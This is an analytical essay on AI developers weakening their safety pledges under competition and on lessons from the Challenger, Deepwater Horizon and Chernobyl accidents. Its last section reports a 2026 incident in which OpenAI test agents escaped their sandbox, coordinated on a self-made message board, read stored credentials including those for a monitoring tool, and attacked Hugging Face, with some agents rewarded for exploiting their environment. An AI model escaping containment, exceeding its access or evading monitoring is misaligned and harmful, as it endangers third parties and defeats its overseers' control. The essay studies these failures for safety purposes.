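The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, regularly rates the developers. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. OpenAI's and xAI's grades had fallen since the winter 2025 edition, while Meta's had risen. On "existential safety", no company got higher than a D+.

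The institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding their pledges to pause. Yet Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The overall grade combines 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade while weakening the pledge that matters most for loss of control.

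### Did competition cause the changes?

Many writers assume that competition has weakened developers' safety commitments. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), one company's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 account by Tommy Shaffer Shane and Jess Whittlestone of growing concern among AI safety researchers. The researchers feared that developers under competitive pressure were quietly raising risk thresholds, releasing models without published safety evaluations and switching off safeguards between model generations. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that competition produces this behaviour regardless of individual companies' ethics.

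A race may have led companies to loosen their policies, but the argument shows only that this is plausible. Several other things would have the same effect.

The wording of the new clauses is better evidence. Anthropic has made its promise to delay depend on having a lead, and OpenAI may adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous system. If the companies had only learned that their old safeguards were unnecessary, they would have had no reason to make these clauses depend on rivals. Companies do have a motive to blame their rivals, because it sounds better than admitting that stopping is expensive. But Anthropic went further and wrote that it would behave differently without close competitors.

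Even so, a company with a clause that permits weaker safeguards may not have weakened them. A company can also pause training without a firm pledge to do so, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026.

Companies may have changed their commitments because they learned more about the risks, rather than because of competition. They wrote their first policies before they had seen the models those policies would govern, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. If this were the main cause, we would expect companies to tighten some rules and relax others after particular test results. DeepMind's April 2026 revision fits this fairly well. But better knowledge doesn't easily explain why a company would drop a pledge to pause, because a company that learns its threshold is too low can raise it and still promise to pause at the new one.

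Another possibility is that the early rules were unworkable, which is close to Anthropic's explanation. If nobody knows how to build the safeguards for the most capable models, a strict pledge could mean stopping indefinitely. However, whether a rule is workable depends partly on competition, because a safeguard that takes two years to build is unworkable only for a company that can't wait that long.

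If changes of leadership explained the policy changes, policies should change after people leave, and at different times in different companies. Leadership changes can't explain much at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei was chief executive both when the company made the pledge and when it withdrew it. Turnover among less senior staff might still have contributed.

Politics could have affected all the American companies at once. Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal requirements for AI safety, so developers had less reason to fear that weak promises would bring strict rules. They may also have become more cautious about what they promised as their policies acquired legal force. Zhu's counts don't support this, since the share of weakenings was 78% in revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards, although companies may have acted in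 anticipation of the law.

If a close race leads companies to weaken their policies, those at the front should have weakened theirs most. By Zhu's counts, 89% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined changes to existing commitments were weakenings, against 62% for the other companies. But the share was only 59% for Google DeepMind, which is also near the front, and 73% for Naver, a South Korean company that is not. Anthropic and OpenAI also published the first two policies, and may simply have promised more to begin with.

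Dated internal drafts would help most to separate these explanations. They could show whether staff proposed a change after a test result, after failing to build a safeguard, or after a rival's launch. Without such records, researchers could use Zhu's published data to check whether companies weaken rules that delay a launch more often than rules that only cost money. Competition would explain that pattern better than new knowledge would. The explanations could also be tested if one company gained a long lead or all of them accepted enforceable limits. Firm pledges to pause should then return if competition was the main cause.

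For now, it's reasonable to think that competition contributed to the clauses about rivals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety commitments. The cause of most of the other changes is unknown.

### Can competition raise standards?

Some people expect competition to produce a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals have to match it. According to *Radical Optionality*, a developer might want to be careful because a catastrophic failure would damage its reputation and could bring stricter regulation.

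The safety policies themselves are the best example. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve have done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But seven of the twelve published their first version between 3 and 17 February 2025. They seem more likely to have been meeting a shared deadline than separately deciding to copy a competitor, so governments probably deserve much of the credit. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) also describes companies' implementation of their policies as mixed.

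*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. The promises followed a summer of incidents at both companies, so shared alarm may explain them as well as rivalry does. In Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark welcomed the step but said that the companies' leaders were "trapped in this race to the bottom" and should push for binding commitments.

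The same article shows how closely OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other. OpenAI tried its latest model on a famous unsolved mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. When companies watch their rivals this closely, bad practices can spread as easily as good ones. Within ten months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all adopted rules under which they take competitors into account when deciding how careful to be.

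As with safer products, competition can reward only what outsiders can see. They can check whether a company has published a safety policy or let evaluators in, but they can't check in advance whether it would keep a promise to stop, which would cost it more than its other promises.

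## Why do organisations that know of a hazard still have accidents?

An AI developer that intends to keep its promise to stop must first recognise that it is time to do so. People in other hazardous industries have often failed to recognise this, even when they had the relevant facts in writing for years. Official inquiries into their accidents could demand memos, test results and testimony, so there is much more evidence about these failures than there is public evidence about AI companies. Researchers have explained the failures in several ways, and they disagree most about whether better management could have prevented them.

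### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner drew on 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). In his account, an organisation starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions to match. Then things happen that don't fit those beliefs. Nobody notices them, or several people each notice a part, or someone explains them away. Turner called this the incubation period, and it can last for years. It ends when a trigger, such as a spark or a night of heavy rain, shows how wrong the beliefs were.

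One of his main cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal mine waste slid down a hillside in October 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren. Waste had slid there before, and three years earlier a local council engineer had written about the danger to the school. But the National Coal Board concentrated on the dangers underground, where miners died, and had no real policy for its waste heaps.

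Turner repeatedly found the same few reasons: people concentrated on a familiar danger and missed another, they dismissed complaints from outsiders, and different departments held different pieces of the information. All of this can happen without anyone knowingly accepting a risk. The low-graded note in the earlier invented case of the coding agent would be typical of an incubation period.

But Turner's explanation works less well when people did put the warnings together and discussed them at many meetings, as they did before the *Challenger* accident.

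### *Challenger*: how damage became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which the company Morton Thiokol made for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the secondary O-ring was meant to hold if the primary failed.

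The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 pressure test, in which the booster joint briefly opened when engineers had expected it to close tighter. This could leave the secondary O-ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote in January 1978 that a proper seal was mandatory to prevent "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". A year later they called the position of Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to either memo.

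Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings, but it damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so a headquarters official signed a waiver less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still assumed the secondary ring would nearly always work.

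After gas damaged two more joints in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The margin was only about 5%, but from then on NASA could treat damage as predicted.

In April 1985, gas eroded a primary ring in a shuttle booster by 0.171 inches, although the latest model gave a maximum of 0.070. The ring had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row. Shuttle programme managers above Marshall apparently didn't know that the constraint existed. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell of Thiokol told the commission that he had proposed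 this because he was asked to.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard as normal. In her account, the same sequence kept recurring. A sign of danger appeared, and engineers formally acknowledged it, studied it, found grounds for calling the risk acceptable, and recorded that decision. Then the shuttle flew and came back safely. The next time engineers found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed none.

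Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Each safe return was only weak evidence that the joint would hold. The shuttle programme had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight. Even if every flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would have happened about one time in twenty.

Vaughan didn't think the managers knowingly broke rules. They followed procedures, which included the waivers. She also blamed what she called structural secrecy, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. For example, after the coldest flight before *Challenger*, in January 1985, the shuttle came back with unusually bad damage. Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a cause for concern. Marshall then reduced the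 matter to a single chart for NASA's most senior review, and the chart didn't mention temperature.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that temperatures at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. According to the Presidential Commission, they advised NASA by teleconference not to launch unless the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight.

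George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He said NASA might then have to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went on arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

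Lund later explained that NASA had always expected Thiokol to prove that a flight was safe, but that evening he and his colleagues had tried to prove that it was unsafe and couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to please a major customer. None of the senior officials responsible for the launch knew that Thiokol had objected, and *Challenger* lifted off with the temperature at the joint at 31°F.

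Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, complained that Vaughan's explanation replaces power with culture. The engineers didn't see a launch in such cold as normal, he argued, and managers overruled them. He seems right about that evening, but Vaughan's account better explains the four years before it, when many of the same engineers had agreed to keep flying with damaged seals. Boisjoly himself told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

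### Drifting towards an accident

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen asked why organisations take on more risk even when nobody decides to. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organisation as moving in a space with three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both tend to move the organisation closer to an accident. People notice costs and effort every day, but nobody knows exactly where safe operation ends. Having several safeguards can make this worse, because someone who skips one sees no harm as long as the others hold. Eventually an ordinary variation in the work that would once have been harmless causes an accident.

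NASA was under both kinds of pressure. It had promised cheap, routine access to space and planned 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990, but the Presidential Commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the programme. Many contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the *Challenger* accident, fatigue contributed to a serious incident in which another shuttle lost liquid oxygen minutes before its planned lift-off. Yet the Commission also found that the safety programme NASA had built for the Moon landings had become ineffective by then.

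### *Deepwater Horizon*: cheaper decisions and a misread test

The drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from BP's Macondo well for 87 days. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US national commission on the spill, describes the many small decisions that led up to the explosion.

The well was about six weeks behind schedule and far over budget. To close it temporarily, the crew had to seal the bottom with cement. The contractor Halliburton had calculated that the job needed 21 centralisers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP used six, partly because its engineers believed the extra ones delivered to the rig were the wrong type. Halliburton pumped its cement even though several laboratory tests had suggested the mixture was unstable. BP also had a team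 on the rig that could have checked the seal, but sent them home because the job seemed to have gone well.

The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk, most of which saved time. It couldn't establish that all nine contributed to the explosion, and it left open whether more centralisers would have prevented it.

The crew still had one good chance to discover the leak. In a negative pressure test, they reduced the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaked in from below. In a sealed well the pressure stays at zero, but here it rose again each time the crew released it, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. They repeated the test on a different pipe, where nothing flowed, and accepted that result. One of them explained the pressure on the first pipe as a "bladder effect", which the commission's experts didn't find credible. Neither the regulator nor the companies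 had a standard procedure for running the test or interpreting its results.

The crew then used seawater to replace the much heavier drilling mud that had been holding down the oil and gas. They missed later signs that gas was entering the well, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well.

Four months earlier, oil and gas had entered another well in very similar circumstances, on a North Sea rig with the same owner, Transocean. That crew closed the well in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons for some of its North Sea rigs, but the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* never received them. Turner described this kind of scattered warning.

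The commission's chief counsel said in 2010 that his team had found no case of anyone consciously putting money before safety. This fits Rasmussen's account, in which accidents can happen without anyone consciously making that choice. However, the finding is a better defence of the individuals than of the companies, because BP had no adequate process for assessing the combined risk of its late changes, and its managers could have created one.

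### Chernobyl: a known flaw that nobody corrected

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its electrical equipment. The best official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their first report.

The reactor had two dangerous features. In some conditions, more steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. Lowering the control rods, which was supposed to slow the reaction, could also briefly speed it up, so an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons, with water underneath. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water,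 so the reaction there sped up.

Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the problem with the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants with reactors of this type and announced that he would change the design, but he didn't. The plants never adopted his recommended limits on raising the rods. People apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and they forgot about the problem.

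The authorities told the plants about the flaw, but nobody used the information to redesign the control rods or write an operating rule. Chernobyl's staff knew less about a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad. The organisations that ran the plants exchanged so little information that the staff didn't know the accident's nature or causes.

On the night of the test, the power fell almost to nothing, and the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, far below the 700 they had planned. They went ahead anyway, with nearly all the rods raised. The rules required at least the equivalent of 15 rods in the core, but the equipment that calculated this figure took 10 to 15 minutes and was 50 metres from the control desk. The operators also thought the limit was for balancing the power across the core, and didn't know that it affected whether they could shut the reactor down safely.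 The extra power from lowering the rods was probably decisive, though the advisers could not be certain what started the final surge.

Soviet officials first blamed the Chernobyl accident on the operators. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted the scientist Valery Legasov as saying that August that the designer's only guilt was not foreseeing their "awkward and silly acts". The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this view in their first report. By 1992 they put more weight on the design and found that several of the operators' supposed violations had been allowed, but they still faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot.

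Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge that night, rejected some of the remaining criticism in Nuclear Engineering International. The advisers had objected to how close the cooling water was to boiling when it entered the core. Dyatlov replied that the regulations allowed this and that operators could not avoid it. He argued that nobody should run a reactor that can explode in such conditions. His objection is hard to answer, but it doesn't excuse continuing a test whose conditions had changed so much. Whether or not the operators were at fault, the designers had three years to correct the rods.

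### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Turner, Vaughan and Rasmussen all describe failures that a better organisation might have avoided. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that with some technologies, even a very good organisation will eventually have a serious accident.

Perrow thought accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways its designers didn't intend and its operators can't see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving no time to step in. Small failures are inevitable in any large system. If the system is complex, a few of them will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets the combination spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called the result a "normal accident" because it follows from the nature of the system, however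 rarely it happens.

His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and workers had left the valves of the backup supply closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling.

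Perrow also thought that such systems need two incompatible kinds of management. People on the spot must be free to improvise, because nobody can plan for every combination of failures. But they must also follow orders exactly, because a tightly coupled system leaves no time to correct a mistake. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. For example, NASA raised the air pressure in the leak test for the shuttle's seals to be surer of finding leaks, but the air then blew more holes in the putty that protected the seals. The share of flights with damage or leaks at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88% after a further increase in pressure.

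Perrow didn't claim that most accidents are normal accidents. He excluded *Challenger*, for instance, because engineers knew which part was likely to fail. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has questioned whether even Three Mile Island qualifies. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning didn't reach Three Mile Island in time. Perrow's best example may therefore have been partly an ordinary failure to pass on a warning.

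### Organisations with very few accidents

From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. These high-reliability organisations ran hazardous technologies with very few serious accidents. The group looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers.

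The carriers suggested an answer to Perrow's dilemma about management. People obeyed their superiors in routine work, but when many aircraft were landing in quick succession, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, attributed the good record to constant attention to small failures. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Aircraft in the air had to land ashore until the crew found it, and the next day the sailor's commanders praised him at a ceremony.

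These studies show that an organisation can run a dangerous technology well for a long time. They are weaker evidence about why, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed. Unlike AI companies, the Navy also doesn't risk losing customers when its operations are delayed.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan chose the American nuclear arsenal as a case that could help decide between the two schools. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he argued that it was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the theory was most likely to fail there. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and it had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

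Sagan found many more dangerous incidents than the public record suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

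In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. It had been watching the station so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a communications failure. If one of the bombs had exploded, it might have destroyed the radar and looked exactly like the attack the bomber was there to confirm. The military had added a safeguard against false alarms without noticing that it could also cause one.

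Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory more than the high-reliability school's. He also found that units concealed or played down failures to protect their reputations, so their superiors often learned the wrong lessons.

La Porte replied that the two schools weren't rivals, because his group had never claimed that good organisations could prevent every accident. The incidents are also an imperfect test, because either people or luck stopped each one before it became a catastrophe, and the records often don't show which. Better management could also reduce faulty wiring and concealment. Sagan's study does establish the narrower but important point that an organisation with a perfect record may have come close to disaster several times without its leaders knowing.

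### Were the warnings clear at the time?

A critic could say that all these accounts benefit from hindsight. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who learned how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who hadn't, and they thought they would have predicted it. Investigators know the outcome, and they can search thousands of documents for the few in which someone predicted it.

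The objection has some force for *Challenger*. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver told the commission that people had considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. On the night before the launch, Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't put numbers on his concern, and somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. These are different accusations, and the second is much easier to make in hindsight.

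One way to allow for hindsight is to consider only what people wrote beforehand and the checks they could have made. The managers that night compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. Had they included the undamaged flights, for which data were available, they would have seen damage to the main joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, since the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data.

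The warnings about the main hazards at Chernobyl, and to a lesser extent on the *Deepwater Horizon*, also look serious without hindsight. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor had described the fault in its control rods three years before the accident. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, the drilling crew found the pressure strange enough to repeat their test, but several of BP's earlier shortcuts look much less alarming without knowledge of what followed.

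Hindsight is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these mechanisms to predict accidents. Public inquiries follow accidents, so nobody knows how many organisations ignored similar warnings or drifted just as far without harm. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often a neglected warning leads to an accident, although they do show how accidents come about.

### Safeguards that fail together

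Organisations often accept a weakness in one safeguard because they have others. Those others help less if they can fail for the same reason as the first.

Suppose a company has three safeguards against the same danger: a test before release, a monitor during use, and a manager who can halt the work. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

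0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand.

Now suppose that deadline pressure disables all three 5% of the time. The testers skip the hard cases, someone turns the monitor's sensitivity down because it slows the work, and the manager doesn't want to hear about delays. The rest of the time, the safeguards fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095,

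or about 5.1%, which is 51 times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the figure only to about 5.0%, while halving the time during which deadlines disable all the safeguards would lower it to about 2.6%. In this example, relieving the pressure helps far more than adding another safeguard.

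An auditor who checked each safeguard separately could easily miss a shared cause of failure. Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in ten, and half of those failures are caused by deadlines, which always make all three fail at once. The auditor would find the same individual failure rates as if the safeguards failed independently, and might conclude that all three fail together one time in a thousand, when the real figure is about one in twenty.

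The 5% in this example is an assumption, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI developers. But a backup can share the weakness of the part it backs up, as happened with the space shuttle's O-rings. When the joint bent, it could unseat the secondary ring, and cold stiffened both rings. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, rubber at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

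### Which mechanisms depend on the machinery?

Turner's incubation period requires only that different people hold different parts of the information and share a mistaken belief about where the danger lies. The normalisation of deviance requires people to make similar decisions repeatedly and see most of them end well. Rasmussen's drift occurs when people feel pressure every day to save money and effort but can't see the safety limit. Deadline pressure can disable several safeguards in any organisation. These mechanisms don't depend on reactors or rockets, so all of them can occur in a software company.

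How prone a technology is to what Perrow calls normal accidents depends on how complex and tightly coupled it is. In his main example, heat and pressure kept the accident going while the operators tried to understand it. Software can be just as complex, but it isn't always as tightly coupled. If a company can pause an AI agent for a week and lose only a week's work, it has time to investigate. It has much less time if thousands of agents are changing systems that other work depends on, faster than anyone can check the changes. How far Perrow's theory applies to AI therefore depends partly on how developers choose to use the technology.

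Engineers could also study physical evidence before an accident, because NASA recovered most of its boosters from the sea and the damage to a ring could be measured in thousandths of an inch. But a near-failure of an AI safeguard may leave no trace unless someone has decided in advance what to record. Organisations could then find it even easier to accept small failures as normal, because they would never discuss many of them.

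## What do the incidents of 2026 show about how AI developers handle warnings?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. This is the best-documented case so far of an AI developer missing warnings, largely because OpenAI published a long technical report on it in August. It wasn't loss of control in the sense used here, because Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and OpenAI had shut down the main model involved by the end of the month.

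### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do, and relies on an isolated environment to contain the model.

The behaviour first appeared in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent kept looking for a way around the obstacle. Within days, other agents in similar difficulties were leaving notes for one another, such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't say in its report what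 the team did next.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff investigated and correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. The agents were using a message board and moving through OpenAI's internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, which failed. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of that service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know at that time that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet the staff who answered the alarm on 27 June had already identified the board.

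Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Another alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July staff discovered that the agents had collected credentials stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about its own agents' attack for a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

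OpenAI was also lucky to get that last alarm. The agents set it off by attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from their attack on Hugging Face. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An intruder with those credentials may be able to disable the monitoring.

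### A short incubation period

Much of this fits Turner's account of how warnings accumulate before a disaster. One team saw the internet access in May, and other teams investigated the alarm in June and the compromised service in July. The leaders who could have connected these events didn't know about the message board.

Turner also found that people watch for a familiar danger and miss a different one. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it concentrated on the agents its staff used for coding, and much less on models in training and testing. On 5 July, staff treated the problem as an ordinary security breach, so they looked for the security hole and closed it. The agents still had the same impossible tasks and had learned to ask one another for help, and they soon found another hole. In STAMP's terms, the staff had the wrong process model, because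 they were dealing with a software weakness when the bigger problem was what the agents had learned to do. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

Ignoring an early sign may also have done more damage than it would in older industries, because a model can learn from the conditions a company leaves in place. OpenAI trained the main model involved while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. It later found that agents in training had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings, and did so more often as one training run went on. Acting on the sighting in May might therefore have changed the model as well as the environment.

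The normalisation of deviance fits less well. NASA repeatedly accepted damaged seals over several years, whereas OpenAI has described only one explicit decision to carry on despite a known problem, on 27 June. The restart on 7 July followed repairs that staff presumably trusted, and six weeks is a short time for a habit to form. But staff may have come to accept warning signs more quickly than NASA did, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things and staff could easily take an alarm as a sign that the test was working. This is a guess, as OpenAI hasn't given the on-call staff's reasons.

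Staff also had no earlier accident of this kind to learn from. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The lack of precedent is a reasonable excuse for not expecting hundreds of agents to organise themselves, but a weaker one for not worrying about escapes, because a METR report published in May had described agents breaking out of their sandboxes. OpenAI had contributed models and information to that report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

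OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The May sighting was hard to recognise as a warning without hindsight, because an agent searching for a missing file doesn't look like the start of an attack. By 27 June, though, the responders had established that agents which should have been isolated were communicating and moving through the network, which was alarming in itself. Judging the responders fairly would also require knowing how many alarms they handled that month and how many were false, which OpenAI hasn't published.

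### Who could have stopped the tests?

After the incident, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights", including who may pause or end a test when agents misbehave, which suggests that people had been unsure. However, the people on call looked at the evidence and thought the test could continue. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that any of them wanted to stop it but lacked the authority.

The *New York Times* gave a different account in September. It reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident because they feared that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the *Times* report in *OpenAI was warned, months before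 the Hugging Face incident* and blames greed.

If the report is right, the people with authority heard the concern and chose speed, so unclear authority was not the problem. That would be closer to Perrow's reading of the night before the *Challenger* launch, when managers overruled engineers, than to Turner's account of scattered warnings. The journalists saw the messages, so this is better evidence than rumour. But the employees are anonymous. They were also worried about monitoring in general, so the emails don't show that executives knew about the message board.

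Some OpenAI staff had complained about security for years. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They worried that outsiders could steal the company's technology, which is a different risk, so their complaints are only indirect evidence about the tests. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show it identifies and responds to risks.

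Courts may settle some of this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment with too little supervision (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*). OpenAI accepted that the incident was serious but called an earlier lawsuit over the break-in "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A trial could bring out emails and drafts like those the *Challenger* inquiry obtained.

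### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the incident involved roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

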